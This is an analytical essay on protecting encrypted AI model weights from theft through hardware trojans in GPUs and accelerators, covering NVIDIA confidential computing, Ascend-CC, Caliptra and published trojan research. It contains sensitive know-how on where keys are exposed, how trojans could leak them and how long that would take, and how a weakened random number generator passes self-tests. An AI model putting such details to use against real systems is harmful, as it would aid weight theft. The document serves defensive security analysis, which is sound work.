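The intruder first stole technical information from the company's development systems, then targeted one of these employees at home. The employee's personal computer had a media program with a known vulnerability, and RAND notes that a fix had been available for more than two years. The intruder used the vulnerability to install a keylogger, captured the employee's password, and used it to open sensitive company material, including the credentials and decryption keys for the cloud backups. The intruder then copied the backups.

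In this case, the attacker got the keys from a home computer before taking the ciphertext from a professionally run storage service, so good security at the storage service didn't protect the backups. A trojan in an accelerator would take the place of the keylogger. It would be far harder to install, but the owner of the weights would have much the same problem.

The passwords inside the vaults had a further layer of encryption, under keys derived from each customer's master password. LastPass didn't have those master passwords, so the intruder took this inner ciphertext without the keys to it. Anyone who has the copies can keep guessing master passwords indefinitely, which puts customers with weak ones at risk. Guessing won't work on a random 256-bit data key, so a thief with encrypted weights needs either a leaked key or a weakness in the encryption.

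### Keeping ciphertext for later

Re-encrypting a model under a new key protects only the copies the owner still controls. A thief who already has the old ciphertext can store it for years at almost no cost. Similarly, LastPass customers who changed their master passwords after the breach didn't change the vault copies that the intruder already had.

A trojan can help this thief only if the old key passes through an infected chip. That can happen before the theft, or afterwards if the owner keeps using the key. If the owner retires the key and destroys every copy before any infected chip handles it, no trojan can leak it.

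The thief could also wait for a weakness in the encryption. No publicly known attack comes close to breaking AES with a 256-bit key, and even a large quantum computer is expected to leave it with roughly the strength of a 128-bit key. Key delivery may be more vulnerable, because the key release system described earlier uses public-key encryption for it. If that encryption uses RSA or elliptic curves, the most common older methods, a large quantum computer could break it. A thief who had recorded the exchange and kept the encrypted weights could then recover the data key without a trojan.

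A stolen model loses much of its commercial value while the thief waits, because better models appear. Thiergart and colleagues worry most about models that could automate AI research, which would be worth far more to a rival now than in ten years. Dangerous abilities don't expire in the same way, since a model that can help someone build a weapon today will still be able to do so later.

### If no ciphertext leaves the facility

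If every encrypted copy stays inside a capped facility, a thief outside gains nothing from a leaked key. This is probably the best objection to the whole argument, and it is correct if the owner can keep every copy inside.

It is hard to guarantee that nobody can steal the encrypted weights. Backups and checkpoints have to stay in the facility, and staff have to destroy old disks on site. The cap on outbound data has to be low enough that the ciphertext can't leak out while the weights are still valuable. The guarantee also has to cover the time before the cap existed, because the key would still decrypt a copy stolen then if the owner never changed it. Finally, nobody can be able to carry the machines away. RAND cites a data facility in Chicago where attackers incapacitated a guard and stole server equipment, the fourth break-in there in two years.

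RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) shows how restrictive such a facility might be. It proposes buildings for running trained models with strictly separated systems, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, fixed software and little physical access. RAND thinks owners could build them now with proven technology, but recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. If the weights were trained elsewhere, the training site and their transfer into the building would need protection too.

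It would be enough to ensure that ciphertext leaving the facility is never encrypted under a key that a suspect chip handles, and this weaker guarantee is easier to keep. For example, an owner could ship a model under one key, decrypt it on arrival in a separate device, and re-encrypt it under a new key for use inside. A trojan in the accelerator could then leak only a key to files still in the building. RAND recommends something similar at its fourth level, where the key protecting the weights is generated inside the trusted execution environment and never leaves it. The device that handles the shipping key would have to be free of trojans, and the owner would have to know exactly which keys reach each chip.

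## Which key opens which ciphertext in a confidential-computing GPU

With NVIDIA's GPUs, the data key that decrypts stored weights normally goes to the CPU and never reaches the GPU. The GPU holds separate session keys for its traffic with the CPU. A trojan in the GPU could leak the session keys, but they wouldn't decrypt a stolen backup of the weights. Some other designs send the data key to the accelerator instead. This protects the weights from a hacked CPU, but it lets a trojan in the accelerator leak the key that would decrypt a stolen backup.

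### From storage to the GPU

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how a developer can run a private model on servers that another company operates. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis from IBM and Ohio State University, traced how data then gets from the CPU to an H100 GPU. Together they give the following path:

1. The developer encrypts the weights under a data key. It gives the key to a key release service, along with a policy on which hardware and software may receive it.
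2. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine (VM) from software the developer has approved and assigns a GPU to it. During start-up, the driver in the VM and the GPU agree on session keys.
3. A verifier sends the VM a fresh random number. Software in the VM collects evidence about the CPU, the GPU and itself, and ties it to that number so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
4. The verifier checks the evidence. If it passes, the service sends the data key to the VM over a secure channel.
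5. The VM reads the encrypted weights and decrypts them with the data key. The CPU encrypts the VM's memory under another key, so other software on the machine can't read the result.
6. The VM encrypts the weights again, this time under a session key, and puts them in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the VM and the GPU can reach.
7. The GPU copies the ciphertext from the buffer, decrypts it, and stores the plaintext weights in a protected region of its own memory.

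The VM needs the staging buffer because the CPU blocks the GPU from reading the VM's private memory. Anyone who controls the host machine can read the buffer too, so only the session key protects its contents.

The last step leaves the weights in plaintext in the H100's protected region, on memory chips inside the GPU's package. The H100 blocks the host from accessing that region. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 has its memory chips outside the package, and NVIDIA (2025) reports in its release notes that this GPU encrypts its traffic with them, which stops someone from reading the data by tapping the wires to the memory.

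### What NVIDIA's design defends against

NVIDIA built these features for people who don't trust whoever runs the servers. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says the design should withstand software attacks, replayed messages, attempts to load outdated software, and basic physical attacks such as tapping the link between two chips. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service from its threat model. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also excludes side channels, flaws in the software that runs the model, and a compromised administrator of the key release service.

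These lists don't cover hardware trojans well. An attacker with a trojan doesn't need to open the chip's package and probe the wiring, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA's table of who may access what covers seven parties, from the model's developer to the end user, but omits the chipmaker and the foundry. The design relies on the chip being what NVIDIA meant to build.

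Attestation doesn't test that assumption. The H100's attestation report has room for 64 measurements, but they cover components such as firmware and configuration, not the circuits. Every confidential-computing system has to trust some hardware, so this limit isn't particular to NVIDIA. But the owner of the weights can't rely on the design to keep a key secret if a suspect GPU handles it.

### The H100's 44 session keys

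NVIDIA has published little about how the H100 manages its keys. Gu and colleagues worked out much of this by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and intercepting calls to an encryption library. Their test machine had AMD processors and eight H100s, though they could assign only one GPU to each confidential VM.

The driver and the GPU begin with a handshake under the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that devices use to prove their identity and set up encrypted sessions. The handshake includes a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. In the simplest version, g and p are public numbers. The driver picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p (the remainder when g^a is divided by p). The GPU picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p. Each then raises the number it received to the power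 of its own secret, and both arrive at the same result:

S = (g^b)^a = (g^a)^b mod p

With well-chosen numbers, an eavesdropper who has recorded both messages can't feasibly calculate S. The driver and the GPU use this shared value to produce a master secret M, from which they derive every session key. Derivations of this kind usually take the form

K_i = F(M, label_i)

where F is a one-way function and each key has its own label. Someone who obtains one session key can't work backwards to M or sideways to the other keys. But someone who obtains M can derive them all, because the labels aren't secret.

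Gu and colleagues list 44 derived keys, which belong to three kinds of specialised circuits, or engines, in the GPU:

| Engine | What it does | Session keys |
|---|---|---|
| GPU System Processor | Manages the GPU and takes part in the handshake | 6: two for commands and replies, two for memory transfers, two for fault reports |
| Secure Processor | Checks and decrypts incoming commands, wipes memory | 6: three for encryption, three for detecting tampering |
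| Copy engines | Move large amounts of data | 32: eight engines with four keys each |

Each copy engine has two pairs of keys, one for ordinary programs and one for the drivers. Each pair has one key for data going to the GPU and another for data coming back. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, fetch the keys for ordinary programs. CUDA is closed-source, so they couldn't confirm what it does with each key, but they think weights and user data are encrypted with the copy engines' keys. If so, at most eight of the 44 keys protect the weights on their way into the GPU.

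The number of keys would not be a serious obstacle to a trojan. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the GPUs use 256-bit AES-GCM for everything that enters or leaves. If all 44 keys are 256 bits long, they total 11,264 bits, which a channel of 1 kilobit per second would carry in about 11 seconds. The eight keys that matter for incoming weights would take about two seconds. The master secret, typically a few hundred bits long, would take less than a second and give the thief all 44 keys.

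Gu and colleagues also looked for gaps in the encryption and found that a compromised host can still read the headers of commands, though not their contents, and can estimate the size of some transfers from how long they take. When they scanned the H100's control registers from the host in confidential mode, 1,042 of about 4.2 million positions still returned values. NVIDIA hasn't published what these registers do. None of these gaps exposed weights, but they would matter more if the secret at risk were only 256 bits long. NVIDIA therefore has good reason to follow the recommendations to encrypt the headers, disguise the timing and explain the remaining registers.

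### What each key opens

The table covers the path described above, in which the VM holds the data key. "Yes" in the fifth column means the key is in plaintext somewhere on the GPU. There may be no single circuit with access to all of these keys.

| Key | Length | Lifetime | Where it is in the clear | Could a GPU trojan read it? | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data key | Typically 256 bits | Until the developer replaces it | Key release service, confidential VM | No | Every stored copy of the weights encrypted under it |
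| Wrapping key | Typically 256 bits | Often years | Hardware security module | No | Wrapped data keys |
| VM memory key | 128 or 256 bits | One run of the VM | CPU | No | The VM's memory, including the data key and plaintext weights |
| Master secret | Typically a few hundred bits | One session | Confidential VM, GPU | Yes | Everything the 44 session keys open |
| Program keys, to the GPU (8) | 256 bits each | One session or less | Confidential VM, GPU | Yes | Recorded traffic to the GPU, probably including weights |
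| Program keys, from the GPU (8) | 256 bits each | One session or less | Confidential VM, GPU | Yes | Recorded traffic from the GPU, such as outputs and checkpoints |
| Other session keys (28) | 256 bits for those that encrypt | One session or less | Confidential VM, GPU | Yes | Recorded commands, fault reports and driver traffic |
| GPU-to-GPU keys (Blackwell onwards) | Probably 128 or 256 bits | Probably one session | GPUs at both ends | Yes | Recorded traffic between GPUs |
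| Attestation key | A few hundred bits | Until the GPU's firmware changes | GPU | Yes | No ciphertext, but it signs attestation reports |

The first three keys are the most valuable for stealing weights, and in this arrangement none of them enters the GPU. A thief with the attestation key might be able to trick a key release service into handing over a data key. But a GPU trojan that leaks only session keys would not let the thief read a stolen backup, checkpoint or weight file.

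### Testing whether the data key stays out of the GPU

NVIDIA's key-release flow and its post about Blackwell GPUs, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, both put the data key in the confidential VM. The GPU's role is to supply evidence for attestation.

The CPU's protections also stop the GPU from searching for the data key. Intel's and AMD's confidential VMs let a GPU access only memory that the VM has marked as shared, partly to contain a malicious GPU, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. The staging buffer is shared, but the data key should be in private memory. None of the 44 keys that Gu and colleagues found is involved in encrypting stored files.

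This is fairly strong evidence, but it covers only NVIDIA's standard arrangement. Software in the VM can send any data to the GPU, so a developer who wanted to load a model faster could send the stored ciphertext and the data key to the GPU and decrypt the weights there. The data key would then be as exposed to a GPU trojan as any session key. Developers who are worried about trojans should check whether their own loading software sends the data key to the GPU.

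The conclusion also applies only to a trojan in the GPU. A trojan in the CPU could reach the data key, the VM's memory key and the plaintext weights as they passed through. Keeping the data key on the CPU makes sense as a defence if the owner has more reason to trust the CPU's supply chain than the GPU's, but it doesn't help an owner who suspects both.

### What a thief could do with session keys

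An attacker who steals session keys also needs a recording of the traffic those keys protected. NVIDIA's 2025 release notes warn that an attacker with physical access or full control of the host could capture ciphertext from the link and try to break it. The warning applies to a mode in which eight GPUs share one VM and can't change their keys during a session. NVIDIA suggests restarting the VM to get new keys.

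Such a recording is much harder to get than a stored file, which a thief can usually copy at any time. Link ciphertext exists only briefly, on the machines running the model, so the thief has to be recording while the weights cross the link. That generally happens once, when the model loads, and afterward the link mostly carries prompts and answers. Training gives the thief more chances because each checkpoint sends a new copy of the weights out of the GPUs.

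A model like Kimi K3 is spread over 64 or more GPUs, and each takes part in its own handshake, so the thief would need a master secret and a link recording for every one. A trojan added at the foundry might be in all of them, so getting the secrets seems much easier than compromising every server, recording all the links at the right moment and moving 1.5 terabytes out of the building. An outbound bandwidth cap applies to these recordings as it does to any other copy of the weights.

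Leaked session keys are a greater danger to the people who use the model. Their prompts and answers are small, so a compromised host could record months of them and easily send them out. For a company mainly concerned with customers' privacy, leaked session keys could be as serious as a leaked data key.

Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the session keys disappear when someone shuts down the VM or resets the GPU. This protects recordings of past sessions from someone who breaks into the machine later, but it doesn't stop a thief who has the recordings if the keys leaked while they were in use.

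### What Blackwell and Rubin change

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and has extended it in the two generations since.

The clearest improvement from Hopper to Blackwell is in protecting the traffic between GPUs, which travels over fast links called NVLink. Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves this traffic unencrypted, which Gu and colleagues attribute to performance concerns. Someone who tapped the links or altered a switch between the GPUs could read it without a key. Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware to encrypt NVLink at close to full speed, according to a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* A user in the same thread later confirmed that it worked on a system with eight B200 GPUs. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential-container software also list the B200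 as supported with several GPUs in one VM.

Encryption now slows inference so little that developers have few reasons to turn it off. NVIDIA tested this on B300 GPUs with Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters. Turning on confidential computing reduced the number of tokens produced per second by 1 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the prompts.

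Encrypting NVLink creates more keys for a trojan to leak. Gu and colleagues expect each pair of GPUs to need its own keys, and eight GPUs make 28 pairs. These are also session keys, and they decrypt recorded traffic between GPUs. Encrypting the link still clearly helps the owner, because a thief who previously needed only a recording now also needs a key.

Another planned change could make GPU trojans more dangerous. Copying everything through the staging buffer is slow, so the industry is developing standards, often called Trusted I/O, that let an approved device read and write a confidential VM's private memory directly. Blackwell is the first NVIDIA generation designed for this. The link hardware encrypts the traffic, so the VM no longer has to encrypt a copy in software. But the VM uses attestation to decide whether to approve a GPU, and a GPU with a trojan could pass it.

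A GPU with access to all of the VM's private memory might be able to read the data key there. Its access would depend on which parts of memory the CPU opened to it. The owner could reduce the risk by decrypting the weights in a separate VM with no GPU attached, or by erasing the data key before giving the GPU access. Gu and colleagues noted that NVIDIA's 590 driver still used staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux gained its first support for the new link encryption in February 2026. Companies adopting Trusted I/O should decide where the data key will be before they switch it on.

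Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, encrypts far more links. VentureBeat reported that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, encrypts every connection among them. The recommended minimum of 64 accelerators for Kimi K3 would fit in one rack, so the weights could travel among all of the model's GPUs over encrypted links. VentureBeat presents this as a way for companies to verify their security cryptographically instead of relying on a cloud provider's contractual promises. That is reasonable with respect to the cloud provider, but the company still has to trust NVIDIA and everyone who helped make the chips.

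Rubin may also weaken the separation between the CPU and the GPU. In the Hopper and Blackwell systems described by Nertney and Mandakolathur, the confidential VM runs on an Intel or AMD processor. An attacker inside NVIDIA's design process could alter the GPU but would need a second operation to reach the CPU, which holds the data key. In the Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA supplies both the Rubin GPUs and the Vera CPUs. If the data key also goes to the CPU in that system, compromising NVIDIA alone could give an attacker access to every chip that handles the key.

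### Designs that decrypt only inside the accelerator

Keeping the data key on the CPU is risky because confidential VMs have a poor security record. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of flaws in AMD's and Intel's versions. An attacker who breaks into the VM gets both the data key and the plaintext weights, however secure the GPU is.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which the CPU only passes along ciphertext it can't read, and the accelerator does all the decryption. The accelerator either generates the key itself and never releases it, or receives the key from an outside service after passing attestation.

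Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5 facilities requires data to be encrypted at its origin and decrypted only by the accelerator. The accelerator must cut off the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt its results before restoring access. It keeps its keys in a dedicated secure element, a protected component that the host can't reach. They say that Blackwell falls short because some of its protections depend on the CPU, and they point to the research system Ascend-CC as a promising approach.

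*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) adds confidential computing to Huawei's Ascend 910A AI accelerator by changing its firmware and supporting software. The developer and the accelerator agree on a key, K_M, using a Diffie–Hellman exchange through the untrusted host, and the accelerator keeps K_M in a security module on the chip. The developer encrypts the weights under K_M and sends them to the host, which copies the ciphertext into the accelerator's memory. The accelerator then blocks the host from that memory, checks that nobody has tampered with the program, and decrypts the weights in place.

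In tests on Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, Dhar and colleagues generally found that the security measures slowed answers by less than 0.1 per cent. Loading takes somewhat longer because the accelerator decrypts at up to 6.1 gigabytes per second. At that rate, decrypting a 24-gigabyte share of a larger model would take about four seconds. Today's largest models are much bigger than those tested, but decryption seems unlikely to stop anyone from using the design.

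Ascend-CC largely solves the problem it was built for, since a hacked host never handles plaintext weights or a useful key. It is more vulnerable than NVIDIA's arrangement to a trojan in the accelerator, because the accelerator holds the key to the encrypted model file and the whole file passes through a host that the design assumes is hostile. A thief who controlled the host could copy the file without having to record the link at the right moment. The key is also smaller, at 128 bits in the prototype. Dhar and colleagues don't claim to protect against this attack, since they trust the accelerator completely and exclude side channels.

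How useful K_M would be to a thief depends on how the developer uses it. It comes from an exchange with one accelerator, so it opens only the ciphertext prepared for that accelerator, and backups encrypted under other keys would remain safe. But a developer with thousands of accelerators would probably find it easier to encrypt the model once and have a key release service send the same data key to every accelerator, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's description allows. A trojan in any one of them could then leak the key that decrypts every stored copy.

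The same choice arises under the SL5 Standard. If a model arrives from another site "encrypted from origin" and only the accelerator can decrypt it, the accelerator must have the key to the ciphertext that travelled between the sites. A thief who copied the drive in transit could decrypt the copy if a trojan in the accelerator leaked that key. Re-encrypting the weights in a separate device on arrival would prevent this, but it would break the end-to-end path. Thiergart and colleagues' secure element would not remove this risk, because it protects stored keys from the host, but the decryption circuit still has to use them.

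The better design depends on which attack is more likely. Hackers who take over a server are a familiar problem, and researchers keep finding flaws in confidential VMs. Putting a trojan in an AI accelerator would take much more effort, so for most companies, taking the CPU out of the path is probably worth the risk. An owner preparing for attacks by the most capable states has more reason to worry about both, and would do better to have each accelerator generate its own key and use it only for ciphertext that stays in the building.

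### Whether the plaintext weights make keys irrelevant

Which chip holds the data key still matters even though the GPU has the plaintext weights in its memory, where a trojan might be able to read them directly. The trojan would still have to send the weights out through a hidden channel, and their size makes that slow.

The strongest reply is that many GPUs could leak at once. If 64 infected GPUs each sent out their own 24 gigabytes at 1 kilobit per second, the whole model would leak in about six years, instead of nearly 400 through a single channel. At 100 kilobits per second, the fastest rate in MIRI's survey for unmodified hardware, it would take about three weeks, which is fast enough to worry about. But the thief would need 64 hidden channels that didn't interfere with each other, a receiver that could tell them apart, and three weeks undetected. If the signals went out over the network,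 their combined rate of 6.4 megabits per second would be about 500 times RAND's example limit for a one-terabyte model.

A thief who already had the encrypted file would need only one infected accelerator that holds the data key. Even at 1 kilobit per second, leaking the key would take a quarter of a second.

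## What a trojan can reach in on-chip key storage

Dedicated key storage on a chip protects keys from most attackers who control the software, and from many who have the chip on a laboratory bench. It protects them much less from malicious logic on the same die, the piece of silicon that holds the chip's circuits. As the OpenTitan trojan showed, a cipher engine (the circuit that encrypts and decrypts) has to receive the key in a usable form, and a trojan connected to the engine can copy it then.

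### How chips store keys

Caliptra is a useful example because its design is public. It is a root of trust that companies can build into CPUs, GPUs and other data-centre chips, and it takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre. CHIPS Alliance (2024), an open-source hardware group, maintains the design and released version 2.0 of its main specification in July 2025. AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA contribute to Caliptra. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips.

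A chip usually needs at least one secret that survives when the power is off. Caliptra keeps this secret, a 512-bit seed, in fuses, which the manufacturer permanently sets to 0 or 1. Hardware can control which circuits read the fuses, so the main danger is someone who opens the package and examines them. For this reason, the fuses hold only an encrypted seed. When the chip starts, a small AES circuit decrypts the seed with a key built into the hardware. The chip then derives its identity keys from the seed and erases the decrypted copy. CHIPS Alliance calls the built-in key a "class" key, which suggests that every chip of one design shares it. If so, a foundry could probably work out the key from the circuits it manufactures.

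Other chips avoid storing the secret. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on tiny random differences between chips, such as how fast signals travel along supposedly identical paths. The chip can regenerate its key from these differences when needed, so someone who examines the chip while it is off finds no key. Measurements on a running chip may still reveal the secret. Becker (2014), in *Intentional and Unintentional Side-Channels in Embedded Systems*, combined simulated power measurements with machine learning and predicted more than 99 per cent of the responses of a PUF based on signal delays.

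While Caliptra is running, it keeps keys in a vault with 24 slots of 512 bits each. Firmware on Caliptra's own processor can choose which key to use, but no wire lets it read or write a slot. Each key also has a label that limits which engines can use it. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, when firmware requests an operation, a control circuit copies the key from the vault into the cipher engine's input register and locks the register so that firmware can't read it. When the engine finishes, the hardware clears the key from the register.

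This is a strong defence against hacking. For the most valuable secrets, CHIPS Alliance assumes the attacker controls all the changeable software on the chip, including Caliptra's own. Such an attacker can misuse a key while in control but can't copy it off the chip.

| Where the key is | Hacked host or firmware | Someone with a probe | Malicious logic on the die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses | Can't read the decrypted secret | May read the fuses after opening the package, but finds ciphertext | Can copy the secret when the chip decrypts it |
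| PUF | Depends on the design | Finds no key while the chip is off, but may learn it from measurements during use | Can copy the key once the chip has regenerated it |
| Key vault | Can use keys but not read them | Has to open the chip and keep it running | Can copy keys from the slots or the wires leaving them |
| Cipher engine's register | Can't read the register | Can measure power consumption, which good designs disguise | Can copy the key while the engine uses it |

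### Why malicious logic is a different attacker

All of these defences assume that the manufacturer built the chip as designed. Trojans break this assumption, so Lee and colleagues put them in a separate category. CHIPS Alliance leaves the foundry's work and the physical countermeasures to the company that puts Caliptra in its chip.

Disguising the key inside the engine doesn't solve the problem. The usual method, called masking, splits the key K into two shares with a fresh random value:

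K = K₁ ⊕ K₂

Each share looks random on its own, so the power that the circuit uses to process one share reveals nothing about K. CHIPS Alliance publishes tests of the AES engine's masking on a programmable chip. With masking off, 50,000 to 100,000 power measurements clearly showed a leak. With masking on, up to 10 million measurements showed only differences that the testers attribute to non-secret data or to the layout of the test chip. This is good evidence that masking works against someone outside the chip. But both shares are on the die, and a trojan that can reach both can combine them to recover K.

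A key vault helps against some trojans. For example, a memory controller that the chip company bought from another firm may contain a trojan, but the controller has no wires to the vault, so, much like hacked firmware, it cannot read the key there. Without a vault, the key might travel over a shared connection where the controller could read it. A malicious foundry, or a malicious employee of the company that designed the key-handling circuits, is more dangerous. The foundry manufactures the whole die and could add a connection to those circuits.

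The vault's protection also ends when the key moves to another part of the chip. In the tests, Caliptra's AES engine took 56 clock cycles to encrypt a 16-byte block with a 128-bit key. At 400 megahertz, it could process at most about 114 megabytes per second, roughly a fiftieth of Ascend-CC's speed. A designer who wants models to load quickly would probably send the data key to faster engines elsewhere on the die, like the copy engines that hold the H100's session keys. Each extra engine is another place where a trojan could find the key. An owner who could tolerate slow loading might do better to keep the key in the root of trust. Decrypting a 24-gigabyte share of a model there would take at least three and a half minutes, or perhaps five with a 256-bit key.

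Caliptra has one defence against supply-chain attacks. After delivery, the owner can program up to 32 bytes of new random data into the fuses, and the chip mixes this with the factory seed to derive a new identity. A thief who copied the seed at the factory then lacks part of the secret. CHIPS Alliance assumes that this thief can't extract the new data later, but a trojan on the die might be able to.

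### Trojans that leak keys from small chips

In *Trojan Side Channels*, Lin, Kasper and colleagues (2009) built two trojans that use this access to vary a chip's power consumption according to bits of the key. They assumed the chip was protected well enough to defeat ordinary side-channel attacks, so the trojan had to create its own leak. One version spreads each key bit over many clock cycles using a pseudo-random code, much as some radios hide a signal below the noise. Someone who knows the code can average out the noise and read the bit, while anyone else sees only slightly noisier power consumption. To leak eight key bits, this version needs fewer than 100 one-bit storage cells and a little extra logic.

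The other version mixes key bits with selected bits of the data being encrypted. Only someone who knows which data bits the trojan uses, and in what order, can read the leak. Lin and colleagues put this version on a programmable chip running at 24 megahertz and identified the leaked part of the key from 20,000 power measurements. *Hardware Trojan attacks on voltage scaling-based side-channel attack countermeasure* describes trojans that need fewer measurements. On a chip that varies its voltage to hide its power consumption, one trojan revealed an 8-bit key after about 150 measurements, and another after about 270. If a trojan leaked a 256-bit key in 8-bit pieces, at 150 measurements per piece, the attacker would need about 4,800 measurements.

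Later trojans are smaller. *Side Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably Secure SCA Protected Implementations* (2020) calls the first power-leaking trojan "moderately large" and notes that imaging can reveal such circuits. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) added no transistors. They changed the electrical properties of two existing gates in a protected AES circuit so that the gates used nearly twice as much energy for some inputs. In simulations, the circuit still gave correct results and resisted many common side-channel attacks, but an attacker who knew about the change could recover the key. In *The First Thorough Side-Channel Hardware Trojan*, Ender, Ghandali and colleagues (2017) similarly altered a masked cipher, whose designers had proved it secure against power measurements, without adding or removing gates. The cipher leaks only after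 the trojan is triggered.

The best evidence from manufactured chips involves radio. Jin and Makris (2010), in *Hardware Trojans in Wireless Cryptographic ICs*, studied trojans that leak secrets through a chip's own wireless signal. Liu, Jin and Makris (2013), in a follow-up with the same title, reported on 40 real chips that combined an AES engine with a short-range transmitter. The chips came in one clean version and two with trojans, which leaked the AES key by slightly altering the transmitted signal. Liu and colleagues found that normal production tests couldn't detect the trojans, because the alterations stayed within the variation that specifications allow for differences between chips.

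A statistical test could detect the trojan by measuring several properties of each chip's signal and looking for chips that don't fit the pattern of clean ones. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the attacker has to encode the key systematically to read it, which leaves statistical structure for the test to find. *Silicon Demonstration of Hardware Trojan Design and Detection in Wireless Cryptographic ICs* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2017) evaluated the method further on the same kind of chip.

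This result is encouraging, but it depends on having clean chips for comparison and a trojan that is active during the test. If the foundry put the trojan in every chip, the buyer has no clean ones, so the dissertation *Hardware Trojans in Wireless Cryptographic ICs* proposes comparing chips with a trusted simulation instead. Jin, Maliuk and Makris point out in *Post-Deployment Trust Evaluation in Wireless Cryptographic ICs* that no test straight after manufacture can detect a trojan that becomes active only in the field. The dissertation therefore adds a small neural network to the chip to check the signal continuously. In *Hardware Dithering*, Kapatsori, Liu and colleagues suggest changing the chip's operating conditions unpredictably while it runs, which leaves less normal variation to mask a trojan.

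### From small chips to accelerators

None of these experiments used a data-centre accelerator. Becker and colleagues noted in 2013 that nobody had found a real hardware trojan and that all the examples came from academia. Newer work is closer to AI but still uses small devices. *A Side-Channel Hardware Trojan in 65nm CMOS*, a set of slides from Tallinn University of Technology, presents a manufactured prototype of a trojan that a rogue employee could add at the foundry. The trojan has a reported precision of 2 microwatts and can leak several bits at a time. The 2025 Wi-Fi trojan that Barbaza and colleagues built to steal AI models ran on a small radio board.

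An accelerator offers a trojan plenty of room, but its power consumption is very noisy. If a trojan changes the power by an amount s and everything else on the chip causes random variation of typical size σ, the number of measurements needed to read one bit is roughly proportional to

(σ / s)²

Ten times as much noise means a hundred times as many measurements. Becker saw the effect of noise even on a small chip. He used the spread-signal method to mark chip designs so that their owners could recognise stolen copies. To find the mark, he analysed 1,000 clock cycles when the AES engine was idle and 250,000 when it was constantly encrypting.

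If an accelerator were a further thousand times noisier relative to the signal, reading one bit would take about 250 billion clock cycles. At one gigahertz, that is about four minutes per bit, or 18 hours for a 256-bit key, so the noise would slow the leak without stopping it. The thousandfold figure is an illustration and could easily be too low, since a two-microwatt signal is two billionths of the roughly one kilowatt that a large accelerator uses. The trojan's designer could choose a stronger signal, but as Lin and colleagues note, this makes the trojan easier for everyone to detect.

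Measuring the power is the bigger difficulty. A researcher can attach a probe next to a small chip, but in a data centre, regulators and capacitors smooth out rapid changes in power before they reach the power cable. An outsider taking measurements there would also attract attention. However, an attacker may not need to be on site. Lee and colleagues cite attacks that read side channels remotely through power-monitoring software. Owners worried about trojans should limit who can see detailed power readings and how precise those readings are.

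The wireless chips' method of hiding a key in the normal variation of a legitimate signal carries over to accelerators, since even an accelerator without a radio sends many signals over its network and power connections. A trojan also has an advantage over an ordinary side-channel attack when the key is rarely in use. An accelerator may need the data key for only a few seconds while a model loads, but a trojan can keep a 32-byte copy and leak it over the following weeks.

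### Keys that an attacker can guess

A trojan that weakens a random number generator doesn't have to send anything. Becker and colleagues showed how this could work in a design based on the generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, using published descriptions of it. The generator collects physical noise and processes it with AES. Each 128-bit output is

r = E_K(c)

where K and c are secret 128-bit values that the generator keeps updating with fresh noise. The trojan fixes K and all but n bits of c at values that the attacker knows. There are then only 2ⁿ possible outputs, although each looks random because AES scrambles its input so thoroughly. With n = 32, the output still passed the standard statistical tests from NIST.

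A machine that can make 2^40 guesses in three hours can make 2^32 in about 42 seconds. A 256-bit key is harder to guess because it needs two outputs. If the generator takes in fresh noise between them, the attacker has to search 2^64 combinations, which would take the same machine about 5,700 years. A state with tens of thousands of machines could do this for an important key.

Shielding and bandwidth caps don't hinder this attack, since nothing leaves the chip except normal output. But the trojan has to be in the chip that generates the data key. That chip is often a server's CPU or a hardware security module, though the attack also applies to accelerators that generate their own keys. Giving each accelerator its own key limits the damage from a leak, but not if an attacker can predict all the keys.

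This generator ran a self-test whenever the chip started, feeding in a known input and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the results with a stored value. Becker calculated that an attacker would need only about two billion tries to find fixed values that produced the right checksum, which a computer can do quickly. Intel had left out the usual test connections for security reasons, so a manufacturer couldn't easily check the generator in any other way. A longer checksum, or test inputs that the attacker couldn't predict, would make the test much harder to fool.

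A simple search for repeated outputs should also expose this trojan. With 2ⁿ equally likely outputs, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 1.18 × 2^(n/2) of them. For n = 32, that is about 77,000 outputs, or 1.2 megabytes. A healthy 128-bit generator would almost never repeat an output in so few. Even n = 64 would require only about 80 gigabytes of output. A differently designed trojan could avoid repeats, though, so passing this test wouldn't prove that a generator is sound.

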